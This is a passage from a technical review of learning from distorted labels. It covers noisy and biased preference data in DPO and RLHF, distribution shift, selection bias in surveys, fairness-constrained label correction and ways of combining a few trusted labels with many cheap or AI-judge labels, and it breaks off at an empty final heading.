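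The adjustment changed the rankings because some systems had harsher raters than others. The system ranked first after adjustment had received scores from several severe raters, including one who mostly used the middle of the scale. This is a good reason not to trust raw averages, but it doesn't show that the adjusted ranking is right, since there was no independent measure of quality to check it against. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the results a proof of concept. They had to fit the model to each system separately because a joint version didn't work, which makes comparisons between systems less certain.

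The model also estimates a rater's severity only relative to the other raters. So if all 15 overrated long summaries, its quality estimates for those summaries would be too high.

### Random flips in preference data

Much of the research on noisy preference data concerns comparisons that somebody has flipped at random. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, ask when ordinary training methods such as DPO can cope with such flips. They assume that a language model's internal representations of the examples form two clusters, one for each correct preference. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the error on new comparisons stays close to zero as long as the share of flips is below

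½ − a term that shrinks roughly as √(log N / N),

where N is the number of comparisons. With looser clusters, the number of comparisons needed to tolerate a share ε of flips grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², apart from logarithmic factors. This is the same factor as for random flips in world one.

Im and Li confirmed the general pattern by training Llama models with up to half of the preferences flipped at random, and with errors that were more likely when the two answers were close in quality. Models whose clusters were further apart tolerated more errors of either kind. Im and Li expect the theorem to hold when the chance of a flip varies between comparisons, with the average chance in place of ε. That can only be true if the variation is unrelated to the features, because in world two the average is 4.8%, far below one half, and the model still gets group B wrong.

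*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) proposes Hölder-DPO, a version of DPO that also tries to find the flipped comparisons. According to the paper's analysis, the method multiplies the influence of a flipped comparison by the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference, raised to a power γ. With γ at its usual value of 2, a comparison with a probability of 90% keeps 81% of its influence, and one with a probability of 10% keeps only 1%. The method also estimates what share of the comparisons are flipped and marks that share, starting with the least probable.

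In place of the truth, Hölder-DPO assumes that a model of people's real preferences would give the flipped comparisons almost no probability. This is reasonable for random flips, which Fujisawa and colleagues tested by flipping up to 40% of the preferences in a film review task and in a set of chatbot conversations. Hölder-DPO did better than the other versions of DPO on both, and it identified the flipped comparisons in the conversations almost perfectly. On the film reviews, its estimates of the share flipped were accurate up to 20% and then fell behind the true share. When the true share was 40%, the estimate was 24% with γ at 2 and 44% with γ at 8, so someone who didn't know the true share couldn't tell which setting to trust.

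They then applied the method to Anthropic HH, a widely used collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, without planting any errors. The method estimated that about 25% of the comparisons were wrong. Removing the comparisons it flagged improved the trained models' answers, as judged by GPT-4. However, in many of the removed comparisons, both answers complied with a harmful request, so the labelers may have had no good answer to choose rather than having made a mistake.

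Hölder-DPO has the same weakness as confident learning. If most raters prefer the longer answer whatever it contains, the model will learn that preference, and a careful rater's choice of a short, correct answer will look like a flipped label. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) weights each comparison separately and can reverse those that don't fit, but it also depends on most comparisons being reliable. Hölder-DPO takes its weights from the model being trained. *TUR-DPO* (2026) warns that this can create feedback loops and recommends taking weights from a source that training doesn't change, such as a separate checker.

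### Biases that most raters share

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves that comparisons alone can't reveal a shared bias. In its model, each rater adds a personal bonus to answers with some attribute, such as length. Suppose length has no real value, but one rater's bonus for long answers is 1.5 and another's is 0.5. Every comparison would have the same probability if long answers were really worth 1 more and the bonuses were 0.5 and −0.5. The data determine the difference between the two bonuses, which is 1 in both cases, but not their average. More comparisons or more raters therefore can't settle whether long answers are better or people overrate length.

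Their method therefore leaves that choice to the developer, who names the attribute and decides how often the trained model should show it. The default is the model's rate before preference training. Ferrara and colleagues tested this on answers signed with first names, using 60 simulated raters who on average favoured names associated with women. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of such a name from about 50% to 96%. The adjusted version kept it at 55% in a small model and 49% in a larger one.

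They also used real comparisons from 227 raters. DPO made the small model's answers 96 tokens longer on average (a token is a word or part of one), and the adjustment removed about half of that increase. Nobody knows whether half was the right amount, because a longer answer is sometimes better.

The adjustment doesn't affect attributes nobody has named, and correcting one bias can strengthen another. When Ferrara and colleagues ran an older length correction at its published strength, answers shrank to 138 tokens and the share of answers with special formatting rose above its level under DPO. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes this as a general problem for reward models that rely on several related shortcuts. It also cites research in which two length corrections more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred longer answers.

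*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) has the reward model score answers against a written rubric, which makes it harder for the model to learn a bias that depends on information outside the rubric. In one test, the reward model still learned to reward sycophancy, although the principles used to produce the preferences discouraged it. Penalising sycophancy directly made the trained models less sensitive to users' stated opinions, but someone again had to decide in advance that agreement with the user shouldn't count as quality.

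A language model may be able to recognise biases that most raters share. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give the example of Linda, a fictional philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Horter and colleagues ask a language model how likely it is that such a bias influenced each preference. They then give the comparison a weight of

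1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D))),

where D is the judge's estimate, θ is the level of suspicion at which the weight falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. The estimate concerns the answer that the rater chose, so a rater who gets the Linda question right keeps a high weight.

They tested this on about 29,000 questions covering 29 cognitive biases. In the simulated preferences, the biased answer won either as often as the sound one or several times as often. The table shows how often the trained models gave the sound answer. The original model gave it 42.4% of the time.

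| Biased preferences for each sound one | Equal weights | Weights from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With equal weights, the models learned the majority answer almost perfectly, as in world two. The judge's weights led them to learn the minority answer instead, even when five out of six preferences were biased. Methods that learn only from the preferences couldn't have done this, because they would have treated the sound minority preferences as mistakes.

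The method uses the judge's assessments in place of the truth, so it works only for biases that the judge can detect. Compared with equal weights, the share of sound answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four that it detected less than 55% of the time.

Horter and colleagues also needed some correct labels. On some biases the judge was consistently wrong about which answer was biased, so they used 20 annotated examples of each bias to identify those biases and reverse the judge's verdicts on them. They also used examples with known labels to choose k and θ.

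## Does treating the distortion as a distribution shift help?

The second lender trains its model on files in which 32% of group B repays, and uses it on real applicants, among whom 80% of group B repays. Statisticians call this mismatch a distribution shift and have methods for handling it. Which method works depends on what differs between the two distributions. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (2026) distinguishes three basic shifts and lists label noise under the one in the last row.

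| Shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Which kinds of case appear | The label probabilities for a given case |
| Label shift | How common each label is | What the cases with a given label look like |
| Posterior drift | The label probabilities for a given case | Which kinds of case appear |

### Weighting the records

Suppose an honest lender collected its records at a branch where half the borrowers belonged to group B, while only 10% of its applicants now do. The usual repair for covariate shift, which *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026) sets out, is importance weighting. Training multiplies the penalty for each record by

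weight = share of such cases among applicants / share of such cases in the records.

Group A's records get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and group B's get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted average penalty on the records then matches, on average, the model's penalty on real applicants.

The weights matter when a model can't fit every kind of case separately. Suppose the law makes this lender treat both groups alike, and it breaks even at a repayment rate of 87%. The rate in its raw records is 85%, so it would refuse everybody. With the weights, the rate is 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 89%, which is correct, so it lends. A model that could estimate each group's rate separately would have found 90% and 80% without weights.

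Large weights make the result unstable, as *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) warns. If a group makes up 10% of applicants but 0.1% of the records, each of its records gets a weight of 100, and a few unusual borrowers can determine the result. More data reduces this instability. Raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 also reduces it, but leaves part of the shift uncorrected.

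In world two, importance weighting has no effect because the files contain the same mix of applicants as reality, so every weight is 1. Giving group B more weight wouldn't help either, because it would multiply the 32% recorded as repaying and the 68% recorded as defaulting by the same number.

Weights that also depend on the recorded label could fix the files. Group B's recorded repayers would need a weight of 0.8/0.32 = 2.5, and its recorded defaulters 0.2/0.68, or about 0.29. But calculating these weights requires the true repayment rate of 80%. According to *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, methods for such general shifts typically estimate the weights from a small labelled sample of the target distribution.

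### When the labels become more or less common

Correcting for label shift requires less information. Suppose a hospital trains a model to recognise a disease that 10% of its patients have, and a second hospital, where the disease is more common, uses the model. Patients with the disease look the same in both places. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) describes two established ways to estimate the disease's frequency at the second hospital without any labels from there.

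One method uses the model's known error rates to estimate how common the disease is at the second hospital. If the model flags 90% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it, and it flags 41% of patients at the second hospital, the share with the disease must be (0.41 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 30%. The other method adjusts each patient's predicted probability to a guess at the new frequency, averages the adjusted probabilities to get a better guess, and repeats. It has performed best in earlier comparisons, but only when the model's original probabilities are accurate.

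The hospital can then weight each label by its new frequency divided by its old one, here 3 for "disease" and 0.78 for "no disease". These weights raise a patient's predicted probability of disease from 25% to 56%. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) points out that the weights are uncertain estimates, so a single best guess may not be enough.

These estimators would not help the second lender, because its new applicants look just like its old ones and an estimator would detect no change. Even if someone told the lender that 89% of all applicants really repay, and it weighted the two labels to match, group B's predicted repayment rate would rise only from 32% to about 42%, and the model would still reject the group. Group A's predicted rate, which was correct at 90%, would rise to 93%. This fails because label-shift methods assume that recorded defaulters look like real ones, but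 in world two, group B supplies 43% of the recorded defaulters and only 18% of the real ones.

### What can be done about posterior drift

The relative signal strength defined by Zhu and colleagues is one measure of posterior drift. General methods for adapting to a new distribution have a poor record here. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites two studies in which none of these methods consistently outperformed ordinary training.

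Extra assumptions can make the drift manageable. *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation* (2018) assumes that the annotator's chance of recording a positive label rises with the true chance. World two satisfies this because group A has the higher repayment rate both in the files and in reality. The lender can therefore trust the ranking, but it still doesn't know where to put the cut-off. If group B really repaid 95% of the time, the same staff would record 38%, and the ranking would be wrong too. *A linear adjustment based approach to posterior drift in transfer learning* (2021) lets the boundary move, but only in ways a few numbers can describe, and it uses a smaller sample from the target population.

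Knowing who labelled each case also helps. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* proves that a model given the labeller's identity can predict labels better than one trained on everyone's labels pooled together. The lender could learn each clerk's habits this way, though it would still have to decide which clerk's labels to trust.

### When the distortion decides who gets a label

Lenders see repayment only from people who got a loan, and surveys hear only from people who answer. The data can then mislead even if every recorded label is right. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact formula for the error in an average:

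recorded average − true average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here f is the share of the population whose values are recorded, σ is the standard deviation of the values in the whole population, and ρ is the correlation between a person's value and whether it is recorded. The formula needs no assumptions about how people came to be in the data, because it follows by algebra from the fact that the error always equals the covariance between the value and being recorded, divided by f.

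Suppose half of 1,000 people are vaccinated, and 12% of the vaccinated and 8% of the unvaccinated answer a survey. That gives 60 vaccinated and 40 unvaccinated respondents, so the survey overestimates uptake by 10 percentage points. In the formula, ρ is about 0.067, the middle factor is 3 and σ is 0.5. If twice as many people in each group answer, 120 and 80, the error is still 10 points. The middle factor falls to 2, but ρ rises to 0.1.

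A very small correlation can make a very large sample no more accurate than a small random one. The effective sample size, meaning the size of a simple random sample that would be equally accurate, is roughly f/((1 − f)ρ²). Meng estimates from a large survey before the 2016 US election that ρ was about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters (f = 0.01), or about 2.3 million people, are about as accurate as 400 answers from a random sample. If half the population supported a candidate, the error would be about 2.5 points, while the usual margin of error would be under 0.1 points.

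In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three surveys of COVID-19 vaccination among American adults with the count of doses kept by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Surveys can rarely be tested this way.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
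| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4.2 points |

In April the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10. The smallest survey's 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 rounds, while the Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and far from that figure. The CDC's count may also be wrong, but even if it were off by 5%, the Facebook survey would still be off by at least 14 points.

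All three surveys weighted their answers. Facebook's weights left out education and race, which explains part of its error, since people without a college degree were underrepresented and less likely to be vaccinated. But the Census survey weighted on education and race and still overestimated vaccination by more than 10 points in late May. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one round of the Axios–Ipsos survey using only age and gender, it overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 for Facebook at the time.

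Weighting on age, education and race corrects covariate shift in those features. The remaining error suggests that vaccinated people were more willing to answer than unvaccinated people of the same age, education and race, which would be posterior drift even if everybody answered truthfully.

Sample size doesn't cause this bias, and small surveys can have it too. In India, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses was wrong by 37 points on average, and one with 2,700 was wrong by 14, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates and found that 29 were clearly off, 24 of them too high.

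Meng's account of selection bias assumes that the recorded values are accurate. Dempsey (2020), in *Statistical Paradoxes in Coronavirus Case-Counts*, finds that when they aren't, selection and measurement errors can magnify, mute or reverse each other. For example, if 20% of people are infected and infected people are one and a half times as likely to get a test, about 27% of those tested are infected. If the test misses 40% of infections and has no false positives, only 16% test positive, so the overestimate becomes an underestimate. Testing more people in the same way would leave the figure at 16%. To correct for the selection, Dempsey combines the case counts with a random sample of 3,658 people in Indiana, which helps to show who was getting tested.

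### Does a model inherit a biased decision-maker's bias?

When a biased official decides whose outcome gets recorded, a model trained on those records may show the same bias or the opposite one. Rambachan and Roth (2020) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that the direction depends on what the model learns to predict.

Suppose a loan officer meets each applicant and forms an impression that is never recorded in the files. Half of group B's applicants seem solid, and 90% of them would repay. The other half seem shaky, and 60% of them would repay. A fair officer approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, which includes all of these applicants. A biased officer requires at least an 80% chance from group B and so approves only the solid half.

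| What the model predicts for group B | Trained on the fair officer's records | Trained on the biased officer's records |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment, among approved applicants | 75% | 90% |
| Approval, among all applicants | 100% | 50% |
| Repayment, counting refused applicants as defaulters | 75% | 45% |

The first row shows what Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal. The biased officer accepts only the strongest applicants from group B, so the model learns a high repayment rate for the whole group. In the other two rows, the model inherits the bias. Reversal makes the model more favourable to the group but not more accurate, since 90% is too high for applicants who repay 75% of the time. Unlimited records from the biased officer would still show a 90% repayment rate.

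They illustrated this with records of street stops by New York police between 2008 and 2013, which included over 350,000 searches. They simulated different degrees of bias against African Americans by treating some searches as if they had never happened. A biased officer searches more African Americans who carry nothing, so searches of African Americans find something less often. As the simulated bias grew, a model trained on the results of searches put fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while models that predicted whether someone would be searched, or that counted everyone who wasn't searched as carrying nothing, put more of them there.

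Reversal requires the official to act on relevant information that is missing from the files. It also requires accurate outcomes, so it cannot occur in world two. Rambachan and Roth explicitly exclude officers who fabricate evidence.

### Using a fairness rule to correct the labels

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, do allow for false labels. They prove that a fairness rule called equal opportunity can lead training to the best classifier, even when a model trained on the same labels without the rule would reject a whole group. The rule requires a model to approve the same share of people recorded as having repaid in each group.

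Suppose half the applicants in each group have strong files and half have weak ones, and that 90% of those with strong files repay, compared with 10% of those with weak files. Staff wrongly record 60% of group B's repayers as not having repaid, regardless of file strength. Only 36% of group B's strong applicants then appear to have repaid, so a model trained in the ordinary way rejects everyone in group B.

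The best rule is to approve strong files in both groups. Out of 100 applicants in group A, 45 repayers have strong files and 5 have weak ones, so this rule approves 90% of repayers. In group B, the staff's errors leave 18 recorded repayers with strong files and 2 with weak ones, so the rule approves 90% of them too and passes the fairness test on the distorted records. A model that rejected all of group B would pass only if it also rejected all of group A, which would produce far more apparent mistakes.

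With label errors alone, the method works if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η) > 0,

where r is group B's share of the population, η is how often the best classifier is wrong, and ν is the share of group B's positive labels that staff flip. In the example, with group B at 10% of applicants, the left side is 0.69. If the groups were equally large, the best classifier erred 30% of the time and staff flipped 90% of the positive labels, it would be −0.23, and the constrained model would reject everybody. When group B is at most a quarter of the population and the best classifier errs less than a third of the time, the condition holds for any ν below 1.

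The proof also assumes that the best classifier approves the same share of each group and has the same error rate in both, with its errors spread evenly. It further assumes that staff misrecord repayers without regard to their features. If staff misrecord only repayers with strong files, Group B has 18 recorded repayers with strong files and 5 with weak ones. The best rule then approves 78% of these recorded repayers and fails the test. Staff who knew about the constraint could misrecord repayers this way on purpose.

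The constraint leads to the best rule in world two, which is to approve everybody, even though the two groups repay at different rates. But it also leads to approving everybody for the honest lender, whose files are identical but whose group B borrowers mostly default. The constraint helps only if someone already has good reason to think the groups are alike in the way it requires.

Blum and Stangl also study a simpler repair, which gives extra weight to group B's recorded repayers until the group's repayment rate matches group A's. In the example, a weight of 4 raises the rate for strong files in group B from 36% to 69% and for weak files from 4% to 14%, so the model again approves only the strong ones. This method can fail if records are also missing. Suppose a quarter of group B really repays, staff record half of those repayers as defaulters, and two thirds of the real defaulters' records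 disappear. The recorded repayment rate is still a quarter, so the method changes nothing. Equal opportunity can still recover the best classifier in such cases.

Heinrich Jiang and Ofir Nachum proposed a more elaborate reweighting method. It trains a model, measures how far the model misses a chosen fairness target, adjusts the training examples' weights and trains again. The target takes the place of the true labels, so this method also depends on choosing a target that the true labels would meet.

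### Reward models that fall behind the language model

In RLHF, people usually compare answers written by the language model before reinforcement learning begins. As training changes the model, its answers look less and less like the ones the reward model learned from. This covariate shift matters because the reward model can't fit people's preferences perfectly everywhere. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that ordinary RLHF may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons.

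The method periodically pauses training to refit the reward model on the old comparisons with new weights, so it needs no new labels. Each comparison's weight is the probability that the current model would write those two answers, divided by the probability that the original model would. If the current model is three times as likely to write one answer and twice as likely to write the other, the weight is 6.

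They tested it using a larger reward model instead of people. The table shows how often that model preferred the trained models' answers to reference answers.

| Task and language model | Ordinary RLHF | Corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
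| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The weights may explain only part of the improvement. RLHF normally penalises a model for moving away from the original model, but this method penalises it for moving away from the model at the last pause. In a single run on summaries, that change alone raised the score from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Ackermann and colleagues also raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep them stable, which flattens them heavily. A weight of a million becomes about 1.01, although the raw weights for long answers can be much larger than a million.

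The correction does not fix rater error. The chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other appears in both the numerator and denominator of the weight, so it cancels out. If raters favour long answers, the reweighted comparisons still reflect that preference, and the refitted reward model learns more accurately how much raters would overrate the current model's long answers. The experiments couldn't reveal this problem, because the large reward model that supplied the training labels was also used to score the results.

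## How much can a small set of trusted labels repair?

The second lender could pay an auditor to check bank statements to find out which borrowers really repaid. Suppose it can afford 100 checks on group B, while the staff's records cover 10,000 of the group's borrowers. Deciding whether to lend takes far fewer than 100 checks. A majority of just five trusted labels would show repayment 94% of the time, while a majority of the 10,000 records would almost never do so. But a lender that sets interest rates needs the repayment rate itself, and it would like to use the records too.

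### Adding back the average gap

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) offers a way to combine the two. It was written for scientists who have a few careful measurements and a large number of machine-learning predictions, but any cheap label can take the place of a prediction:

estimate = average cheap label + average of (trusted label − cheap label) on cases that have both.

In group B, the records show 32% repaying. The auditor should find that about 80 of the 100 audited borrowers repaid, while the records show about 32, a gap of 48 percentage points. Adding that gap to the recorded 32% gives 80%, the true rate. The lender doesn't have to know how the staff choose which records to falsify, as long as the audited borrowers are a random sample of the group. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that survey statisticians have used the same formula for decades under the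 name "difference estimator".

The estimate is right on average, but 100 borrowers are too few to measure the gap precisely. The gap is 1 for the 48% of borrowers who repaid but were recorded as defaulters, and 0 for everyone else, so the standard error of its mean is √(0.48 × 0.52/100) = 0.050. The auditor's 100 labels alone would give a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.040, so adding the 10,000 records made the estimate less precise.

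The remedy is to rely on the records less:

estimate = average trusted label + λ × (average cheap label in the large set − average cheap label in the audited set).

If the audited borrowers include more recorded repayers than the group as a whole, they are probably a slightly lucky sample, and the formula lowers the estimate to allow for that. A weight λ of 0 ignores the records, and a weight of 1 gives the plain correction. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight even if the cheap labels are biased, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes. The best weight for n trusted labels and N cheap ones is

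λ = covariance of trusted and cheap labels / ((1 + n/N) × variance of cheap labels).

For group B this is 0.064/(1.01 × 0.2176), or about 0.29, and the standard error falls to 0.038. The lender could get the same precision by auditing 113 borrowers and ignoring the records, so the 10,000 distorted labels add about as much precision as 13 more trusted labels would.

### Why a million records would be worth no more

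If the supply of cheap labels is unlimited, the variance of the estimate is

(variance of trusted labels − 2λ × covariance + λ² × variance of cheap labels) / n.

With the best weight, this becomes (1 − r²) × variance of trusted labels / n, where r is the correlation between the cheap labels and the trusted ones. Combining n trusted labels with the cheap ones therefore gives an estimate as precise as n/(1 − r²) trusted labels would give alone, and the formula no longer depends on the number of cheap labels. The table shows the most that cheap labels can add to 100 trusted ones.

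| Correlation with the truth | Worth in trusted labels |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.34 (group B in world two) | 13 |
| 0.51 (group B in world one) | 36 |
| 0.90 | 426 |
| 0.99 | 4,925 |

Increasing the number of records from 10,000 to a million would make them as useful as 13.3 trusted labels, up from 13.2. Auditing ten times as many borrowers would raise that to about 130, because the lender could then estimate the gap more precisely.

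Because the method assumes so little, it gets less information from the distorted labels. If the first lender knew that a fault had flipped exactly 20% of its labels at random, it could correct for the flips arithmetically, and 10,000 records would be as informative as about 2,600 trusted labels. Without that knowledge, the same records are only as informative as 36 trusted labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many trusted labels a study needs with a given pool of predictions, and warns that researchers who count predictions as real labels will plan samples that are too small.

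In practice, the lender also has to estimate the best weight from its trusted labels. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023), which introduced the weight, describes tuning it as "essentially never worse" than using either estimate, but Mani and colleagues show that this holds only with enough trusted labels. If the data follow a normal distribution, the tuned estimate beats trusted labels alone only when the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). Choosing the weight on one half of the trusted labels and applying it to the other half keeps the estimate unbiased for other kinds of data, but requires a correlation above 1/√(n/2 − 2). These rules are only a rough guide for yes-or-no labels. By them, group B's records start to help after about 11 audits, or 22 with the split.

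On a dataset of protein predictions with a correlation of 0.81, the split version needed about 20 trusted labels before it did better than using those labels alone. The unsplit version tended to be more accurate, but its confidence intervals were too narrow, containing the true value 87% of the time with 20 labels. These limits matter because people most want help from cheap labels when they have very few trusted ones.

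### Correcting an AI judge's preferences

Developers increasingly ask a language model to compare answers in place of people. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same correction to such judges. Their main method, DB-DPO, adjusts the penalty that DPO minimises:

1. Calculate the average penalty on the comparisons that the judge labelled.
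2. Have the judge label the comparisons that people labelled too, and measure how much the penalty changes when its label replaces theirs.
3. Subtract that average change from the penalty in the first step.

If different models wrote the answers in the two sets, importance weights make the human-labelled set resemble the other one.

Their guarantee limits how far the trained model's reward can fall short of the best achievable. Apart from constant factors, the limit is

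(v/N)^¼ + (vν/n)^¼ + √ν × (error in the importance weights),

where N is the number of AI labels, n the number of human labels, v the flexibility of the model and ν the rate at which the judge disagrees with people. More AI labels shrink only the first term. Halving the second takes 16 times as many human labels, or four times as many under stricter assumptions.

Xia and colleagues tested the method on three tasks and gave the judge a different bias in each. A fifth of the labels were trusted. The table shows how often the trained model's text beat a reference text.

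| Task and the judge's bias | DPO on mixed labels | DB-DPO | DPO on trusted labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, favours the first option | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, favours length | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Chatbot answers, favours text it would have written | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

(The last column replaces every label with a trusted one, so it shows what the correction is aiming for.)

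The correction closed between 29% and 55% of the gap. On summaries, DB-DPO with 10% trusted labels did about as well as ordinary DPO with 30%. These are useful gains, but each result comes from a single trained model. The trusted labels also came from models instead of people, with a sentiment classifier labeling the reviews and Claude Haiku 5.5 labeling the data for the other two tasks. The same models scored the results in the table. A second judge, GPT-6 Luna, also preferred DB-DPO to ordinary DPO on the latter two tasks, but by smaller margins.

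The main results also omit an obvious comparison with a model trained on the trusted fifth alone. DB-DPO applies the correction at full weight, like the plain estimate that made things worse for group B. When the task is to estimate an average and the labels are evenly split, the full correction beats using the trusted labels alone only if the judge agrees with those labels more than 75% of the time. These judges agreed 63% to 67% of the time. Training a language model is a different problem, so DB-DPO might have done better or worse than that model.

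Trusted labels can also show that a suspected bias is not a bias. Ferrara and colleagues proved that comparisons alone can't show whether long answers are better or raters overrate length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that correcting for length helped when the extra length was padding. In a set of human-scored summaries, however, the longer ones tended to be better, and the correction reduced the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%. The paper therefore uses a few trusted comparisons to decide whether to correct.

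### Which comparisons to collect

Suppose an LLM judge overrates long answers to coding questions and underrates long answers to everyday questions by the same amount. The errors cancel on an even mixture of the two, so a check against human labels finds no length bias. If an algorithm then selects the comparisons expected to be most informative, and most of them are about coding, the judge's labels favor long answers overall. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that selecting comparisons can reintroduce bias in a calibrated judge's labels in this way.

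Their method estimates people's preferences and the judge's bias together, from judge labels on the chosen comparisons and a separate set of trusted human labels. It avoids comparisons in which the two would look alike. If the more accurate answer is also the longer one in every pair, a judge's choices can't show which quality it was responding to. With one preference and one bias to estimate, the useful information is

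A − C²/D,

where A is the apparent information about the preference, D is the information about the bias and C measures how far they overlap. If A is 100, D is 50 and C is 60, only 28 of the 100 units are really about the preference. The method also gives priority to preferences that would change what the trained model does.

Du and colleagues tried this with 17 AI judges on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. On average, the resulting policy's estimated shortfall was 29.1% smaller than under a design that ignored the overlap. The method relies on a description, learned from past labels, of how the judge departs from people, and errors in that description can make the method do worse than the design that ignored the overlap.

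Some of a judge's bias can be removed without trusted labels. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) models a judge's log-odds of preferring one answer as the difference between the two answers' scores, plus a fixed bonus for whichever answer comes first. Showing the judge the same pair in both orders is enough to separate the bonus from the score difference. For example, if a judge prefers answer A 80% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the bonus explains the gap, and removing it leaves a 67% preference for A.

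The judge's remaining preferences may still differ from people's, and here DIAL does need human comparisons. A ranking of N chatbots based on n human comparisons alone has an expected extra prediction loss of about (N − 1)/(2n). If the method instead takes a ranking scale from the judges and uses the human comparisons only to fit d numbers, the loss is about

d/(2n) + Δ,

where Δ is the part of people's preferences that the judges' scale can't express. With 20 chatbots and a single number to fit, relying on the judges is better as long as n × Δ is below 9. If Δ is 0.01, that means up to about 900 human comparisons. After that the human comparisons do better alone, because Δ doesn't shrink however many of them there are.

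DIAL therefore sets how much to rely on the judges by estimating how well each setting would predict new human comparisons. Cai and colleagues tested it with over 410,000 judgments from 21 AI judges. On Chatbot Arena, its rankings agreed well with people's even when human comparisons were scarce, whereas a ranking from human comparisons alone needed 800 before it reliably gave a finite answer. With only 2,000 AI judgments, the adaptive version kept improving as human labels were added, while a version that fixed the judges' scale in advance barely improved.

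### Knowing where the labels are unreliable

Trusted labels go further if the developer knows where to spend them. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies preference feedback that is biased on a share α of prompts and uninformative on the rest. There are two possible worlds, which differ only in which answer is better on the biased prompts. The labels there lean one way or the other by ε, so that they favour one answer with probability ½ + ε. After n labels, any method's expected loss in at least one world is at least

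(γ/4) × e^(−nακ), with κ = 4ε × artanh(2ε),

where γ is the loss from acting on the wrong world. If α and ε are both 0.1, the bound is 11% of γ after 100 labels and under 0.01% after 1,000. So although the paper's subtitle is "Why the Gap Always Wins", this gap closes as labels accumulate, unlike the error floor in world two.

Gaikwad then adds a calibration oracle, which tells the developer whether a prompt is in the biased region. The developer collects labels only on prompts in that region and takes a majority vote. With the same numbers, about 230 labels reduce the expected loss to 1% of γ. The developer has to look through around 2,300 prompts to find that many in the biased region, but doesn't have to pay for labels on the other 2,070.

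The oracle shows where the feedback is biased but not in which direction, so the vote works only if the labels in that region mostly favour the right answer. Gaikwad's definitions describe the labels in one of the two worlds as favouring the worse answer. If they are taken literally, the data are identical in both worlds and a vote can't distinguish between them. In world two, even if an oracle flagged group B, the lender would still have a majority of records showing default.

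The flag would still tell the lender which applicants to audit. Auditing five flagged applicants would give the lender a 94% chance of making the right decision, whereas five random applicants would include an average of only 0.5 borrowers from group B. Gaikwad suggests building an approximate flag from a small audited set or from disagreement between two models, though disagreement would miss any error that both models had learned.

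### Many weak labels or a few good ones

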